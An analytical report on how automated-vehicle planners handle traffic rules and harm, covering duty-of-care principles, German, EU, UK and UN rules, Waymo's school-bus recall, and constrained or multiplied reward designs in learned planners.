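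Reed and colleagues conclude that nobody can write down every justified exception in advance. They propose an "ethical goal function", a formula that scores actions by what society values, with road safety as the main value. The car would compare the risk of obeying a rule with the risk of breaking it. They think it would be difficult to reserve the formula for emergencies, because designers would have to define an emergency. But if the formula applied on every trip, traffic law would become one consideration among others, and a car that underestimated the risk of speeding would speed when it should not.

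The consultation shows which arguments people find persuasive, but its respondents chose to take part and do not represent the public. Their disagreement over two fairly simple rules still suggests that a designer cannot infer the right exceptions from common sense alone.

### The duty of care

Gerdes later took a stricter view of traffic law. According to Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars*, he and collaborators at Ford asked whether the company's policy of always following the law should apply to automated driving. Their answer appeared in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022).

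They argue that the traffic code is only one part of the law. American drivers also owe other road users a duty of care, meaning reasonable care not to harm them. Courts and jury instructions explain how this duty fits with the code. A Texas court held that a driver may leave the lane, when prudent, to avoid a fallen branch or a cyclist who has strayed from a bike lane. The defence of necessity excuses some other breaches. In Florida, for example, the danger must be real and imminent, the driver must have had no reasonable alternative, and the harm avoided must outweigh the harm caused.

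From this, D'Amato and colleagues derive an order of priority:

- The car maintains its duty of care to every road user, and may not breach its duty to one person to resolve a conflict with another.
- It may break the traffic code to avoid or lessen an imminent collision if no lawful manoeuvre would do and nobody else's protection suffers.
- Otherwise it obeys every explicit traffic rule.
- Where a rule calls for judgement, with words such as "practicable", the car may choose the reading that helps traffic move, provided that the risk is reasonable.

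They define zones around the car to make this usable in a planner. The outermost zone marks where other people's movements might force an uncomfortable manoeuvre. The duty-of-care envelope, inside it, is the smallest distance to others that counts as reasonable care. This distance varies with speed, weather and the type of road user. The innermost zone marks a collision, with a small allowance for sensor error.

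When the planner predicts a collision, it looks for a trajectory in this order:

1. It avoids the collision, keeps the duty-of-care distance from everyone and obeys the code.
2. It avoids the collision and obeys the code, but gives up that distance from the person or object it is about to hit.
3. It avoids the collision by breaking the code, keeps its distance from everyone else, and ends either back within the code or in a safe state.
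4. If none of these exists, it brakes and steers as hard as necessary to reduce the impact, still keeping its distance from everyone else.

Suppose a pedestrian steps onto a two-lane road with a double yellow line, too close for the car to stop. If the other lane is empty, the car crosses the line. If a vehicle is coming, the car stays in its lane and brakes, although it will hit the pedestrian. The car may break traffic law in an emergency, but it must always protect third parties. The published requirements include no further step for when it cannot protect third parties either.

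This reverses part of the 2016 scheme. Gerdes and Thornton's three rules treated hitting a pedestrian as worse than hitting a vehicle, so their car would have swerved into the oncoming vehicle if it could not otherwise spare the pedestrian. Under the newer principles, the pedestrian's danger cannot override the other driver's claim not to be hit. The planner no longer has to predict who would be hurt worse, and it does not bring uninvolved people into a crash.

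The scheme can also be harsh. The planner would accept a certain collision with the pedestrian rather than swerve too close to an oncoming car, because even a near miss breaches the duty-of-care distance. Whoever sets the size of the envelope therefore decides how much danger to a bystander is too much. D'Amato and colleagues warn that an overly large envelope removes evasive options, and they think the safe distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety is considerably larger than the law requires.

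The envelope also covers only the distance between the automated car and others. In Goodall's example of the distracted driver, the endangered pedestrian never comes near the automated car, so the envelope test would not detect the danger.

D'Amato and colleagues reject Gerdes and Thornton's weighing of traffic rules, except in emergencies. They find no clear legal defence for breaking an unambiguous rule just because everyone does. They also see an advantage for lawmakers, because if automated cars obey the code, changing it changes how they drive, whereas human drivers are far less certain to adapt. They accept that strict obedience may slow the cars down, and want developers who think a rule is pointless to raise it with regulators.

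Much then depends on which rules count as unambiguous. Where the traffic code lets drivers cross the centre line to avoid an obstruction, the developer may classify a double-parked vehicle as an obstruction, so that a car stuck behind it can pass without breaking the law. In a later talk, *How Duty of Care Defines Society's Top-Level Safety Requirement for Automated Vehicles*, Gerdes proposed the duty of care as the overall safety goal, leaving developers some freedom to differ in how they translate "reasonable" into engineering terms.

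### When human reasons trigger a new plan

Waiting behind a slow cyclist endangers nobody, so necessity would not excuse crossing a line to overtake. *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*, from Delft University of Technology, is more permissive. It builds on meaningful human control, which requires an automated system to respond to the reasons of the people it affects. A monitor runs alongside the planner and scores how well the car's behaviour fits the reasons of a policymaker, a cyclist and the car's driver.

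Each score lies between 0 and 1. It starts at 1 and falls once the car's behaviour passes a limit:

policymaker's score = e^(−0.2 × d), where d is how many metres the car is over the centre line

driver's score = e^(−0.2 × (t − 10)), where t is how many seconds in total the car has spent within 12 metres of the cyclist

The driver's score stays at 1 for the first ten seconds. The cyclist's score depends on how close the car is and how long it has followed within 8 metres, with a cyclist's maximum tolerance set at five seconds. If any score drops below 0.7, the monitor triggers a search by the planner for a new trajectory. By these formulas, that happens after nearly 12 seconds of close following, or when the car is about 1.8 metres over the line.

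The team simulated a car that came up behind a cyclist on a narrow two-way road, with and without the monitor.

| | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | follows the cyclist, speeding up and slowing down | follows at first, then overtakes |
| Time to reach the goal | 35 s | 18 s |
| Driver's score at the end | 0 | 1 |
| Centre line | never crossed | crossed briefly |

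With the monitor, the driver's score triggered a new plan at 11.5 seconds. Until then, a large weight on the traffic-rule term had made the planner avoid the oncoming lane almost as strongly as an obstacle. Replanning could lower that weight temporarily, which allowed the car to use the lane. The policymaker's and cyclist's scores fell during the overtaking and recovered afterwards.

The team formally writes the 0.7 thresholds as hard constraints. Enforcing them that way would make the problem infeasible on a narrow road, because waiting eventually violates the driver's threshold and overtaking violates the cyclist's by bringing the car too close. In practice, traffic law is nearly a constraint until a threshold is violated, and then it becomes a cost that other considerations can outweigh.

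The alarm indicates that someone's reasons have gone unmet for too long, not that breaking the rule is right. Here the reason was the driver's impatience. If the designers had allowed 60 seconds instead of ten, the car would have reached its goal without crossing the line. The team leaves the choice between conflicting reasons to later work and notes that a threshold cannot capture judgements such as whether it is safe to pass with oncoming traffic. One scenario shows that the mechanism works, but not that it would choose well elsewhere. In a doctoral thesis from the same group, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, Suryana (2026) goes on to score whole trajectories and select among them, with a term for balance between the people affected.

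### Germany's ethics commission

Official texts fix some of these choices and leave others to designers. In 2016 the German transport ministry (BMVI) convened a commission of lawyers, philosophers, engineers, industry executives and others, led by a former constitutional judge. The ministry published the commission's twenty rules in *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017).

When harm is unavoidable, the commission puts human life first, so the car must accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to people. The commission knew this ranking could go wrong, since damaging a road tanker might cause an oil spill, and damaging a power line might black out a city and injure people indirectly. It kept the simple ranking because engineers could implement it and because it should reduce harm in most cases.

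Other rules are prohibitions. The car may not distinguish between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition. Those who create traffic risks may not sacrifice uninvolved people. The commission also forbids "offsetting" victims, or sacrificing one person to save several, but says general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.

To reconcile these two positions, the commission compares such programming with compulsory vaccination. Before anyone knows who will be in a crash, a program that lowers everyone's risk equally is in everyone's interest, including that of the people it later harms. Once particular people are in danger, the car must not treat one of them as a means of saving the others. This distinction is hard to maintain in software, because a program written beforehand to minimise injuries will sometimes steer towards one person to avoid several.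 The commission could not agree on what to do when several people are in imminent danger and the only question is how many will survive.

The report allows a balance elsewhere, so regulators may license automated driving if it promises less harm overall than human driving, even though some risk remains. It also states that no ethical rule always puts safety before freedom, and applies this to questions such as whether the state may force people to use automated cars.

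### The German Road Traffic Act

Germany turned part of this into law with an act that the Bundestag dates to 12 July 2021. The act added provisions on driverless cars to the country's Road Traffic Act, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909). Section 1e requires such a car to have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If the car cannot avoid harming one thing or another, the system must consider their importance and give human life the highest priority. If the car cannot avoid endangering one life or another, the system may not weight those lives differently by personal characteristics.

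The statute thus combines a ranking with a constraint on what information the car may use, like the one that keeps age out of the Munich harm model. It does not repeat the commission's ban on offsetting victims, and its wording leaves open whether the car may consider how many people are at risk.

The statute makes traffic rules a hard constraint that a human can override. The car must be able to follow the rules by itself. If it could continue only by breaking traffic law, it must put itself in a "minimal-risk condition", stopping in the safest possible place with its hazard lights on and with due regard for traffic. It then proposes a manoeuvre and sends data to a technical supervisor, a person who decides whether to approve the manoeuvre. If the supervisor prescribes a manoeuvre that would endanger people, the car must not carry it out and must remain in, or return to, the minimal-risk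 condition.

A car behind a slow cyclist can lawfully continue at the cyclist's speed, so this procedure would not begin. A car behind a parked van that it could pass only by breaking the law would stop and request a human decision. Under the German approach, a human decides whether to depart from the rules, whereas the Delft monitor uses a formula.

That makes the number of supervisors important, as the backlog of requests during San Francisco's blackout showed. The statute defines the technical supervisor as a natural person. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, asks lawmakers in *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026) to let a company fill the role and divide the operational duties among its staff, so that fleets can grow. The detailed licensing rules are in the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung*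 (2022), amended in May 2026.

### European, British and UN rules

An expert group advising the European Commission published twenty recommendations in 2020. Three of its members, including Reed, also worked on the study of speeding and pavements. Reed and colleagues report that the first recommendation requires, at a minimum, that automated cars not increase physical harm to their users or to other road users compared with conventional driving. Because the requirement covers both groups, greater safety for passengers does not make up for greater danger to cyclists. It constrains the results of a whole fleet but gives little guidance on any single trajectory. The fourth recommendation calls for careful thought about when a car might break traffic rules but does not list the cases.

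Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle qualifies as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally. "Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. The government must also issue a statement of safety principles that aims for safer roads overall and for cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, the standard British law already uses to define careless driving. The Act therefore treats even legality as a matter of acceptable risk, much as Wongpiromsarn's rulebooks do, and leaves the acceptable level to be worked out under the principles.

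UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping, mainly on motorways. The system must follow the traffic rules of the country it is in and must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. It must also avoid a collision if it can do so safely without causing another. These requirements are constraints, although words such as "reasonably" leave room for judgement. The last requirement resembles the duty-of-care approach, since the system need not cause a second crash to prevent the first.

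| Text | Main form | Status |
|---|---|---|
| German ethics commission | ranking, with prohibitions | advice from 2017, partly taken into law |
| German Road Traffic Act, section 1e | ranking of harms; traffic law as a constraint with human release | binding law since 2021 |
| EU expert group | minimum level of safety for each group | advice from 2020, not binding |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | balance, with thresholds of acceptable risk | passed in May 2024; full implementation planned for the second half of 2027 |
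| UN Regulation No. 157 | constraints, qualified by reasonableness | in force since 2021; a broader regulation was due for adoption in June 2026 |

None of these texts specifies weights for a cost function. The German rules come closest to a specification, but they do not specify how much risk of injury justifies a given amount of property damage when neither is certain. A car that strictly ranked avoiding injury above avoiding property damage would cause any amount of damage to reduce the chance of injury even slightly. Every strict ranking has this problem, because a trivial gain in a higher-ranked value outweighs any loss in a lower-ranked one.

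### Robotaxis and the rules

Robotaxis have broken traffic rules, and their operators intended only some of these violations. The Wall Street Journal reported in late 2025 that Waymo had made its cars more assertive after their caution held up other traffic. Assertive driving can be legal, for instance when a car takes its turn promptly at a junction. But in September 2025, police in San Bruno, near San Francisco, stopped a Waymo car after an illegal U-turn and could not issue a ticket because the car had no driver. A California law that took effect in July 2026 lets officers send the company a notice of the violation instead.

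The best-documented violations involve school buses. American drivers generally have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, because children may be crossing. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that a Waymo car in Atlanta failed to remain stopped for such a bus on 22 September 2025, and that the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation in October. The school district in Austin, Texas, then reviewed footage from its own buses and found more cases.

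By 20 November the district had counted 19 illegal school bus passes, or about 1.5 a week. The district asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon (Community Impact, *Waymo recalls software after self-driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses*, 2025). Four days later the regulator asked the company whether it had complied and whether it had fixed the software (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo announced a recall on 5 December but declined to suspend service (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

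The Washington Times (2025) reports that the recall covered 3,067 cars, all of which had received new software between 5 and 17 November. One fault had affected the whole fleet, and one update could reach every car faster than fines or driving lessons could change the behavior of 3,000 human drivers. But officials in Austin reported at least three more violations after the update.

Waymo said that the update had made its cars better than human drivers at stopping for school buses, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall regarding self-driving cars*. Even if that is true, it doesn't address the district's demand. Waymo compared violation rates, as a regulator might under a standard of acceptable risk, but the district treated stopping for a school bus as a condition a car must meet to be on the road at those hours.

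On 12 January 2026, six vehicles in Austin, at least one of them a Waymo car, passed a stopped school bus without crashing. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) opened an investigation that also covers a similar incident two days later. The regulator's separate inquiry covers how Waymo designed the system to comply with school-bus laws, Good Morning America reports. The recall documents describe what the cars did, but do not establish whether the software misread the bus's signals or gave the rule too little weight. The NTSB had not determined the probable cause when it published its account of the January incidents.

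## Does the distinction survive in planners learned from data?

Investigators who want to know why a car passed a school bus can look up the relevant rule and its weight in a conventional planner. If a neural network chose the trajectory, they may find neither. Training adjusts the network's millions of numerical parameters until the car drives well, but no single parameter represents stopping for school buses.

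### How a planner learns to drive

In imitation learning, a network learns to copy recorded driving. *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* (Andrews, Carpentier and Sathya, 2026) uses a simple version that minimises the average squared difference between the network's controls and those an expert driver chose in the same situations. The network can pick up bad habits this way, such as exceeding the speed limit. Its errors can also build up, because each one takes the car further from the situations in the recordings.

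In reinforcement learning, the network drives in a simulator and learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Both methods produce a policy, a function that turns what the car observes into an action or a trajectory.

The formula that engineers write to train the planner can still contain costs and constraints. But on the road, the trained policy may produce an output without scoring alternatives or testing them against a limit. To double the penalty for speeding, an engineer can change one number in an MPC planner but has to retrain a policy of this kind.

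### A limit that holds on average

Constrained reinforcement learning keeps reward and cost separate during training. It looks for the policy π that

maximises J(π) subject to D(π) ≤ η

where J is the expected total reward of a drive, D is its expected total cost, and η is the limit. The cost might measure the risk to other people, for example, and the reward might measure progress.

A common method combines the two with a multiplier λ, which is never negative:

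J(π) − λ × (D(π) − η)

Training changes the policy to increase this quantity. It also updates the multiplier:

new λ = max(0, λ + s × (D − η))

where s sets how quickly λ changes. Suppose the limit is 1, λ is 2 and s is 0.5. If the average cost is 1.4, λ rises to 2.2, so the cost counts for more in the next round. If the average cost then falls to 0.8, λ drops to 2.1. It settles when the average cost equals the limit, or falls to zero if the policy would stay below the limit anyway.

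The multiplier is therefore a weight that is adjusted during training. Designers choose the acceptable risk, and training finds the trade-off between progress and risk. With an ordinary weighted sum, designers choose that trade-off themselves and then find out how much risk it produces.

But the limit applies to the average over many drives. Suppose it is 0.75:

| Policy | Cost of each of 99 trips | Cost of the 100th trip | Average cost |
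|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.700 |
| B | 0.2 | 50 | 0.698 |

Both policies satisfy the limit, although policy B produces one very dangerous trip. A hard constraint on each trip would rule out policy B. Designers could instead limit the average over the worst few per cent of trips, which would also exclude it but would still allow rarer disasters. The average also depends on the simulator's scenarios, so a policy that meets the limit there may exceed it in a city with more cyclists.

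### Ethical and selfish training

*Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) applied this method. Its policy chooses a speed, a sideways position and a planning time of up to two seconds. Conventional software then computes a smooth trajectory and follows it.

In the ethical mode, the cost combines three of the Munich planner's principles: total risk, equality and care for the worst-off. In the selfish mode, it includes only the risk to the car. The team trained the policies on 1,300 scenarios from Waymo's public traffic recordings and tested them on 75 others, with cost limits of 0.6, 0.75 and 1.

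Dangerous moments are rare, so most training steps have a cost close to zero, and the policy learns little about risk from them. The method therefore replays most often the experiences that the network predicted worst. The network also has a memory of recent observations.

For comparison, the team trained policies with the risk cost as an ordinary penalty in the reward, and one policy with no risk cost. The table shows average risks in the test scenarios.

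| Training | Risk to the car | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|
| No risk cost | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| Penalty in the reward, selfish | 0.040 | 0.164 |
| Penalty in the reward, ethical | 0.045 | 0.158 |
| Limit of 0.6, selfish | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| Limit of 0.6, ethical | 0.029 | 0.071 |

In one scenario, the car came up behind a cyclist on a two-way road with dense oncoming traffic. The policy with no risk cost tried to overtake through a small gap, while the ethical policy with a limit of 0.6 stayed behind the cyclist.

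The evidence is mixed for Li and Okhrin's conclusion that considering other people's safety also makes the car safer. With a limit of 1, the selfish policy had a lower risk to the car (0.025) than the policy that considered others (0.031). The two modes are hard to compare, because the same number limits a different quantity in each. Once a policy meets its limit, the constraint does not push the risk any lower, so a selfish policy does not necessarily make the car as safe as possible.

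The advantage of a limit over a penalty is also uncertain. The team used one fixed penalty setting for each mode, and a larger penalty might have matched the limit's results. The results varied widely between scenarios too. For the ethical policy with a limit of 0.6, the standard deviation of the risk to others was 0.074, slightly more than the average.

A policy trained under a constraint may still violate it. The team also trained one version without the selective replay and another without the memory. Both used the same kind of multiplier, but neither consistently met the limit of 1 in ethical mode.

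Actual collisions remain a weighted cost in this design. The reward gives 25 points for arriving and deducts 10 for hitting a vehicle. It deducts 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, the same as for leaving the road. The policy limits estimated risk but only penalizes collisions, whereas Gerdes and Thornton wanted collision avoidance to be the constraint.

### A "hard constraint" with a weight of 0.3

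Sometimes designers call a term a constraint although it works as a cost. Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethical Decision Head*, trained a network to take over when braking can no longer prevent a collision. It chooses between staying on course, swerving left and swerving right. The training reward is

R = 0.3 × R_base + 0.7 × R_learned

According to the paper, R_base "encodes hard safety constraints". R_learned comes from a second network. People choose the more ethical of two trajectories, and training adjusts the network's scores to better predict those choices. If two trajectories score A and B, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 1 / (1 + e^(B − A)).

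Because the formula adds the two terms, R_base works as a weighted cost. The training software limits the learned scores to between −3 and 3, so they can change the difference between two actions' totals by at most 0.7 × 6 = 4.2 points. If breaking a safety rule lowered R_base by 10, the total would fall by only 3, and a strong human preference could outweigh it. A penalty of more than 14 would outweigh any preference and could therefore act as a constraint, but Mbrice and colleagues do not give the size of the penalties in R_base.

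The system does have a hard constraint elsewhere. The network scores five actions, but the designers block two of them, braking and accelerating, by adding −1,000,000,000 to their scores, so the network cannot select either one, whatever it learns.

The team trained the system on 160 written scenarios and tested it on another 40. Under the utilitarian version, the correct action was the one that injured the fewest pedestrians, and the policy chose it in 42.5 per cent of the test scenarios. When the team removed the human preferences and trained the policy directly on the reward from the environment, accuracy reached 90.3 per cent. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the second is the peak of a training curve.

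Swerving left was correct in half of the 200 scenarios, but the policy with human preferences never did so and was right less often than a policy that always swerved left would have been.

Mbrice and colleagues argue that the raters preferred self-sacrifice or inaction to steering harm towards someone else, and that the policy learned this preference faithfully. But there were only two raters, and the paper also reports that the preference network overfitted to noise in their choices, which would mean it did not learn their values faithfully. The test measured how often the policy minimised casualties, not how often it broke the safety rules in R_base, so it cannot show how often preferences overrode those rules.

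### Conflicting constraints in training

Andrews and colleagues study what happens when a network has to learn from demonstrations that conflict with its constraints. A simulated toy car drives around a track, and a pedestrian sometimes appears suddenly at a crosswalk. The demonstration driver then brakes at a rate between 2 and 3. One constraint limits total acceleration, including braking and cornering, to 2.5. The other requires the car to brake hard enough to stop before it reaches the pedestrian:

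braking ≥ v² / (2 × d)

where v is the car's speed and d is the free distance. At a speed of 1.9 with 0.6 of free distance, the car must brake at 3.0, so it cannot satisfy both constraints.

The team kept such examples because they show how an expert handles an emergency, and it gave the pedestrian constraint priority. The training method combines multipliers with squared penalties. Over 15 rounds, the penalty strength stayed at 15 for the pedestrian constraint and fell from 5 to 1/3 for the acceleration limit. The team tested each policy in 2,000 simulated drives.

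| Driver | Drives with a collision |
|---|---|
| Demonstration driver | 18% |
| Policy with only the acceleration limit | 31% |
| Policy with both constraints at equal priority | 14% |
| Policy with the pedestrian constraint first | 0% |

When the acceleration limit was the only constraint, the policy could not brake hard enough and hit more pedestrians than the driver it had copied. When the acceleration limit and the pedestrian constraint had equal priority, the policy compromised between them and fully satisfied neither. When the pedestrian constraint had higher priority, the policy exceeded the acceleration limit where necessary to satisfy it.

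The team proves that, for convex problems, the method satisfies the higher-priority constraint if possible, then violates the lower-priority one as little as it can, and only then imitates the expert. This is a lexicographic order, but training applies it to the policy as a whole. Neural networks do not meet the proof's conditions, so the result for the toy car is only experimental. Even with no collisions in 2,000 drives, the true collision rate could be as high as about 0.15 per cent.

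On the track, nothing checks the trained policy's braking against the formula. The network also receives only a signal for whether a pedestrian is visible, not how far away the pedestrian is. It has to infer how hard to brake from the car's position and speed, which may not work at a different crosswalk.

### Multiplying progress by a penalty

Most reward formulas add up separate terms, with the problems that the audit by Knox and colleagues found. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, multiply instead. At each time step, their policy earns

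progress × p₁ × p₂ × … − T

where progress is the percentage of the route that the car covers in that step. Each factor p is 1 while the car obeys a rule and lower while it breaks it. A collision or running a red light ends the drive, with T equal to 1. Otherwise T is 0.

Suppose a car covers 0.2 per cent of its route per step at the speed limit and 0.3 per cent when speeding. If the formula subtracts 0.05 for speeding, the car earns 0.25 per step, more than it would at the limit. If the formula instead multiplies by 0.5, the car earns only 0.15. The multiplied penalty grows with the progress made while speeding, so speeding would have to more than double the car's progress to earn more per step. Even then, speeding could not earn more over the whole route, because the total progress is always 100 per cent.

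This limit on the total also closes a loophole in an earlier reward formula called Roach, which added up points for speed, position and direction. A car stopped at a red light received full points for correct speed. Some policies learned to wait through the short green phase and collect more points at the next red.

A multiplied penalty has no effect on a stationary car, because zero progress times any factor is still zero. Jaeger and colleagues note that designers can apply a penalty over several time steps, so that the penalty still takes effect once the car moves.

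They treat a collision as a hard constraint because it ends the drive and forfeits all further reward. The best possible drive therefore contains no collisions. But a policy that cannot drive perfectly still trades collisions against progress, and the points lost in a crash depend on where it happens. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, a crash after 10 per cent of the route loses 91 points, and one after 99 per cent loses 2. A drive that crashes halfway scores 49 and a parked car scores 0, so this formula also ranks crashing above staying parked. The team deliberately kept the collision penalty, T, small because a policy can learn to stay parked when the penalty is large.

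The multiplied reward worked better only when each training update used more data. The scores in the table come from a CARLA benchmark and combine the share of the route completed with penalties for violations.

| Reward | 256 samples per update | 1,024 samples per update |
|---|---|---|
| Roach, added terms | 34 | 2 |
| CaRL, multiplied terms | 21 | 38 |

With the larger updates, the Roach policy learned to stand still on many routes, which earned good points for position and direction. The CaRL policy could learn from much more data, and it scored 64 after training on 300 million samples in total. The best planner trained by imitation scored 62.

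A hand-written planner still did better, scoring 73, although it received information about upcoming hazards that a real car would not have. On nuPlan, CaRL scored 91.3 when other vehicles followed their recorded paths and 90.6 when they reacted to the car, while a rule-based planner scored 92.8 and 92.1. Both simulators gave CaRL exact information about its surroundings, and the team has not tested it on a real car.

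### Constraints learned from human driving

A planner can also learn its constraints from data and keep a simple cost function that engineers wrote. Rezaee and Yadmellat (2021) did this at Huawei in *How To Not Drive*, using recordings of traffic on an American motorway. Their planner generates 91 candidate trajectories from seven sideways positions and 13 speeds. A neural network discards those it classifies as forbidden, and the planner chooses the remaining one with the lowest cost.

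The team trained the network by repeatedly letting the planner choose trajectories under the current constraints. Trajectories that differed too much from human driving served as examples of what to forbid, and the human drivers' trajectories as examples of what to allow.

In this design, the distinction still holds while the car is driving. The planner cannot choose a trajectory that the network has rejected, however low its cost, and engineers can adjust the cost function without retraining the network. But nobody wrote the constraint down, so a regulator cannot read it as a rule. If most drivers in the recordings speed, the network may also learn to accept speeding.

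In tests, 0.5 per cent of the planned trajectories led to a collision and 0.3 per cent left the road. In about 1.6 per cent of cases, the network rejected every candidate, so a learned constraint can make a planning problem infeasible, as a written one can. The tests covered single plans rather than continuous driving, and the other vehicles did not react to the car.

### Checking a plan before the car follows it

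Engineers can also place a separate checker between a learned planner and the car's controls to test each proposed trajectory against explicit conditions. If a trajectory fails, the checker can have the planner generate another, switch to a fallback plan, or alter the trajectory as little as possible, as a control barrier function does.

For instance, a learned planner might propose driving at 15 metres per second, 20 metres behind a car travelling at the same speed. Under the assumptions of the earlier example, the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety formula gives a safe distance of 25.7 metres. A checker that used this formula would reject the plan and make the car brake, regardless of why the network had proposed it.

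A checker restores hard constraints on individual trajectories, but it also restores the risk that no trajectory will pass. It can test only the conditions that designers have managed to define. For example, it can measure the gap to a cyclist, but whether the car drives considerately still depends mostly on what the planner has learned.

The benefit depends on how independent the checker is of the planner. Suppose a planner proposes a dangerous trajectory once in 10,000 plans, and the checker misses one dangerous trajectory in 100. If their errors are independent, the car follows a dangerous trajectory once in a million plans. If both rely on the same perception software and that software fails to detect a pedestrian, the planner may propose a dangerous trajectory and the checker may approve it.

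### What Waymo and NVIDIA disclose

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how the company combines a large learned model that generates trajectories with a separate onboard layer that verifies them. The model also produces a structured description of the scene, including objects and road layout, which makes such checks possible.

Waymo trains the planner in simulation with reinforcement learning, using rewards and penalties for its actions. Another model, the Critic, evaluates the driving. Its criteria include safety, compliance with traffic law, smoothness and comfort, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Traffic law can therefore affect the planner twice, through feedback during training and through the checker on the road.

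The August 2026 post describes the checker as a "hard backstop" that tests every trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, but also calls it AI-based and mentions reinforcement learning among its techniques. A learned checker can reject a trajectory outright, but it may misclassify which trajectories break a rule, and engineers cannot prove its behaviour as easily as a fixed formula's.

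The checker may not be fully independent of the planner either. According to the 2025 post, the same part of Waymo's model generates both the trajectories and signals for validating them. The planner, the simulator and the Critic also derive from one underlying model, so they could fail in the same situations.

Waymo does not disclose the checker's rules, how it ranks them or what the car does after a rejection. The company published the 2025 post in the same month as its school-bus recall but did not explain in it whether the checker covered school-bus laws. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads the company's onboard software, warns against relying on a single end-to-end system, in which one network handles everything from sensor data to driving decisions. He points out that even the best AI models still hallucinate and a car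 cannot undo the consequences.

NVIDIA, which supplies chips and driving software to carmakers, runs an end-to-end model alongside a conventional system with separate perception, prediction and planning (NVIDIA, 2025). In the company's product brief, safety guardrails and checks for anomalies and uncertainty lead to either a "Validated E2E Plan" or a "Fallback Plan". NVIDIA describes a similar arrangement in its software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA, where the end-to-end system does the core driving and a conventional one adds redundancy and guardrails.

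NVIDIA describes the guardrails in the safety software for robotaxis as "deterministic, rule-based functions". A deterministic function always gives the same output for the same input, which makes it easier to test than a learned checker.

NVIDIA says that Alpamayo 2 Super, one of its newer driving models, can produce a trajectory, a written reason for it and a short label such as "yield" or "stop". Developers can check whether the trajectory matches the label, which can reveal a plan labeled "stop" in which the car keeps moving. But a trajectory that matches its label can still be dangerous or illegal. The model is open, and although its 34 billion parameters make it too large to use directly in a car, developers can use it to train smaller models.

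NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* describes pairing the Alpamayo model with "independent safety checks" but does not specify what they test. The product brief also omits the rule for choosing between the two plans. If the checks reject only trajectories that would lead to a collision, obeying traffic law depends on what the end-to-end model has learned. If they also reject every illegal trajectory, traffic law is a hard constraint.

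## Do constraints and costs correspond to duties and consequences in ethics?

A hard constraint works much like a moral duty, and a weighted cost works much like a calculation of consequences. Gerdes and Thornton based their chapter on this resemblance and matched parts of a planner to three moral theories.

| Part of the planner | Theory | What the theory holds |
|---|---|---|
| Cost function | consequentialism | the right act is the one with the best consequences |
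| Hard constraint | deontology | some acts are wrong even if they would have the best consequences |
| Choice of weights | virtue ethics | the right act is what a person of good character would do |

Constraints and costs correspond least closely to virtue ethics, which is about character and judgement rather than weights that someone chose in advance. Gerdes and Thornton still think that their taxi, which puts extra weight on comfort, shows the virtues of a good chauffeur, and that their ambulance, which keeps wider margins, follows the medical principle of doing no harm.

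A planner recalculates the best action at every step, which Gerdes and Thornton compare to act consequentialism, the view that each act should be judged by its own results. A constraint resembles a duty because it rules out some actions regardless of how their results compare. Gerdes and Thornton conclude that neither consequentialism nor deontology, the ethics of duties, is enough for a car. When their planner's constraints conflict, it falls back on slack penalties, which are costs for violating constraints, so it switches from duties to consequences when the stakes are highest.

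### Duties apply to acts

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick described rights as side constraints, meaning that agents may pursue their goals only through acts that violate nobody's rights. This has the form of a constrained optimisation problem. However, a side constraint limits the agent's own acts and does not set a goal of reducing the total number of violations. *Duty and Doubt* gives the example that deontologists think it is wrong to break a promise even to stop other people from breaking more of theirs.

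According to Tarsney's *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, a theory contains a constraint against some kind of act if it forbids one such act even when that act would prevent several more. Suppose a planner has only two trajectories available, one that hits a parked car now and another that hits two parked cars a second later. If each collision carries a penalty of W, the planner chooses the first trajectory because its total penalty is W rather than 2W, as most people would want when only parked cars are involved. By Tarsney's test, this planner has the goal of minimising collisions rather than a constraint against them.

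Deontologists also often distinguish doing harm from allowing it. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, imagines a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. If an automated car brakes, the motorcyclist slides into the pedestrians and they die. If the car accelerates into the motorcyclist, the motorcyclist dies and the pedestrians are unharmed. Keeling thinks braking is permissible, although more people die, because the car would only be allowing their deaths.

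A ban on collisions gives the same answer, because the pedestrians never touch the car. It does worse in Goodall's example of the distracted driver. The stopped car would break no duty by staying where it is, since the other driver would be the one who hits it. But a constraint against contact with other vehicles does not distinguish between hitting and being hit, so if the car can escape by pulling away, it must, regardless of the danger to the pedestrian.

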